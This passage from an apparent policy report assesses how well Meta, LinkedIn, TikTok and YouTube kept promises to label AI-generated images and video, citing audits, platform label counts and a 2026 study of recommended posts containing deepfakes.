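The evidence against Meta is the strongest. Its 2024 promise covered images, and Instagram failed to label 90 of the 105 in Indicator's second audit. The Washington Post's clip does not count against that promise, because Meta had not said it would label video. LinkedIn and TikTok had said they would, and both failed to label a clip with a valid manifest. LinkedIn had largely fixed this by March 2026, at least for OpenAI and Google content, while TikTok was still failing to label OpenAI's files in September. YouTube fell short of Google's general aim of helping people understand how content was made, but it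 did not break a specific promise in Richardson's post.

Platforms have reported large numbers of labelled items, but these figures can't show how often labelling works without a count of the AI content that went unlabelled. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days in October 2024, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. TikTok has reported over 3 billion labelled items in total.

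Commitment 5 was meant to let users tell whether content was AI-generated, and posts already in circulation are a harder test of that than fresh uploads. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also examined 500 posts that the four platforms had recommended in August 2026. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "war", "storm" and "Trump", and the researchers identified 43 of the 400 as deepfakes. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43 (33%). The researchers could not establish whether a signatory's tool had made the other 29, or whether someone had removed their marks, so those posts do not prove that any developer broke its promise.

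Some AI posts in the sample had a visible mark of their origin in the picture itself, separate from any platform label. In 14 of them, the mark was just a small Gemini sign in the bottom-right corner, and the researchers doubted that an average user would always understand it.
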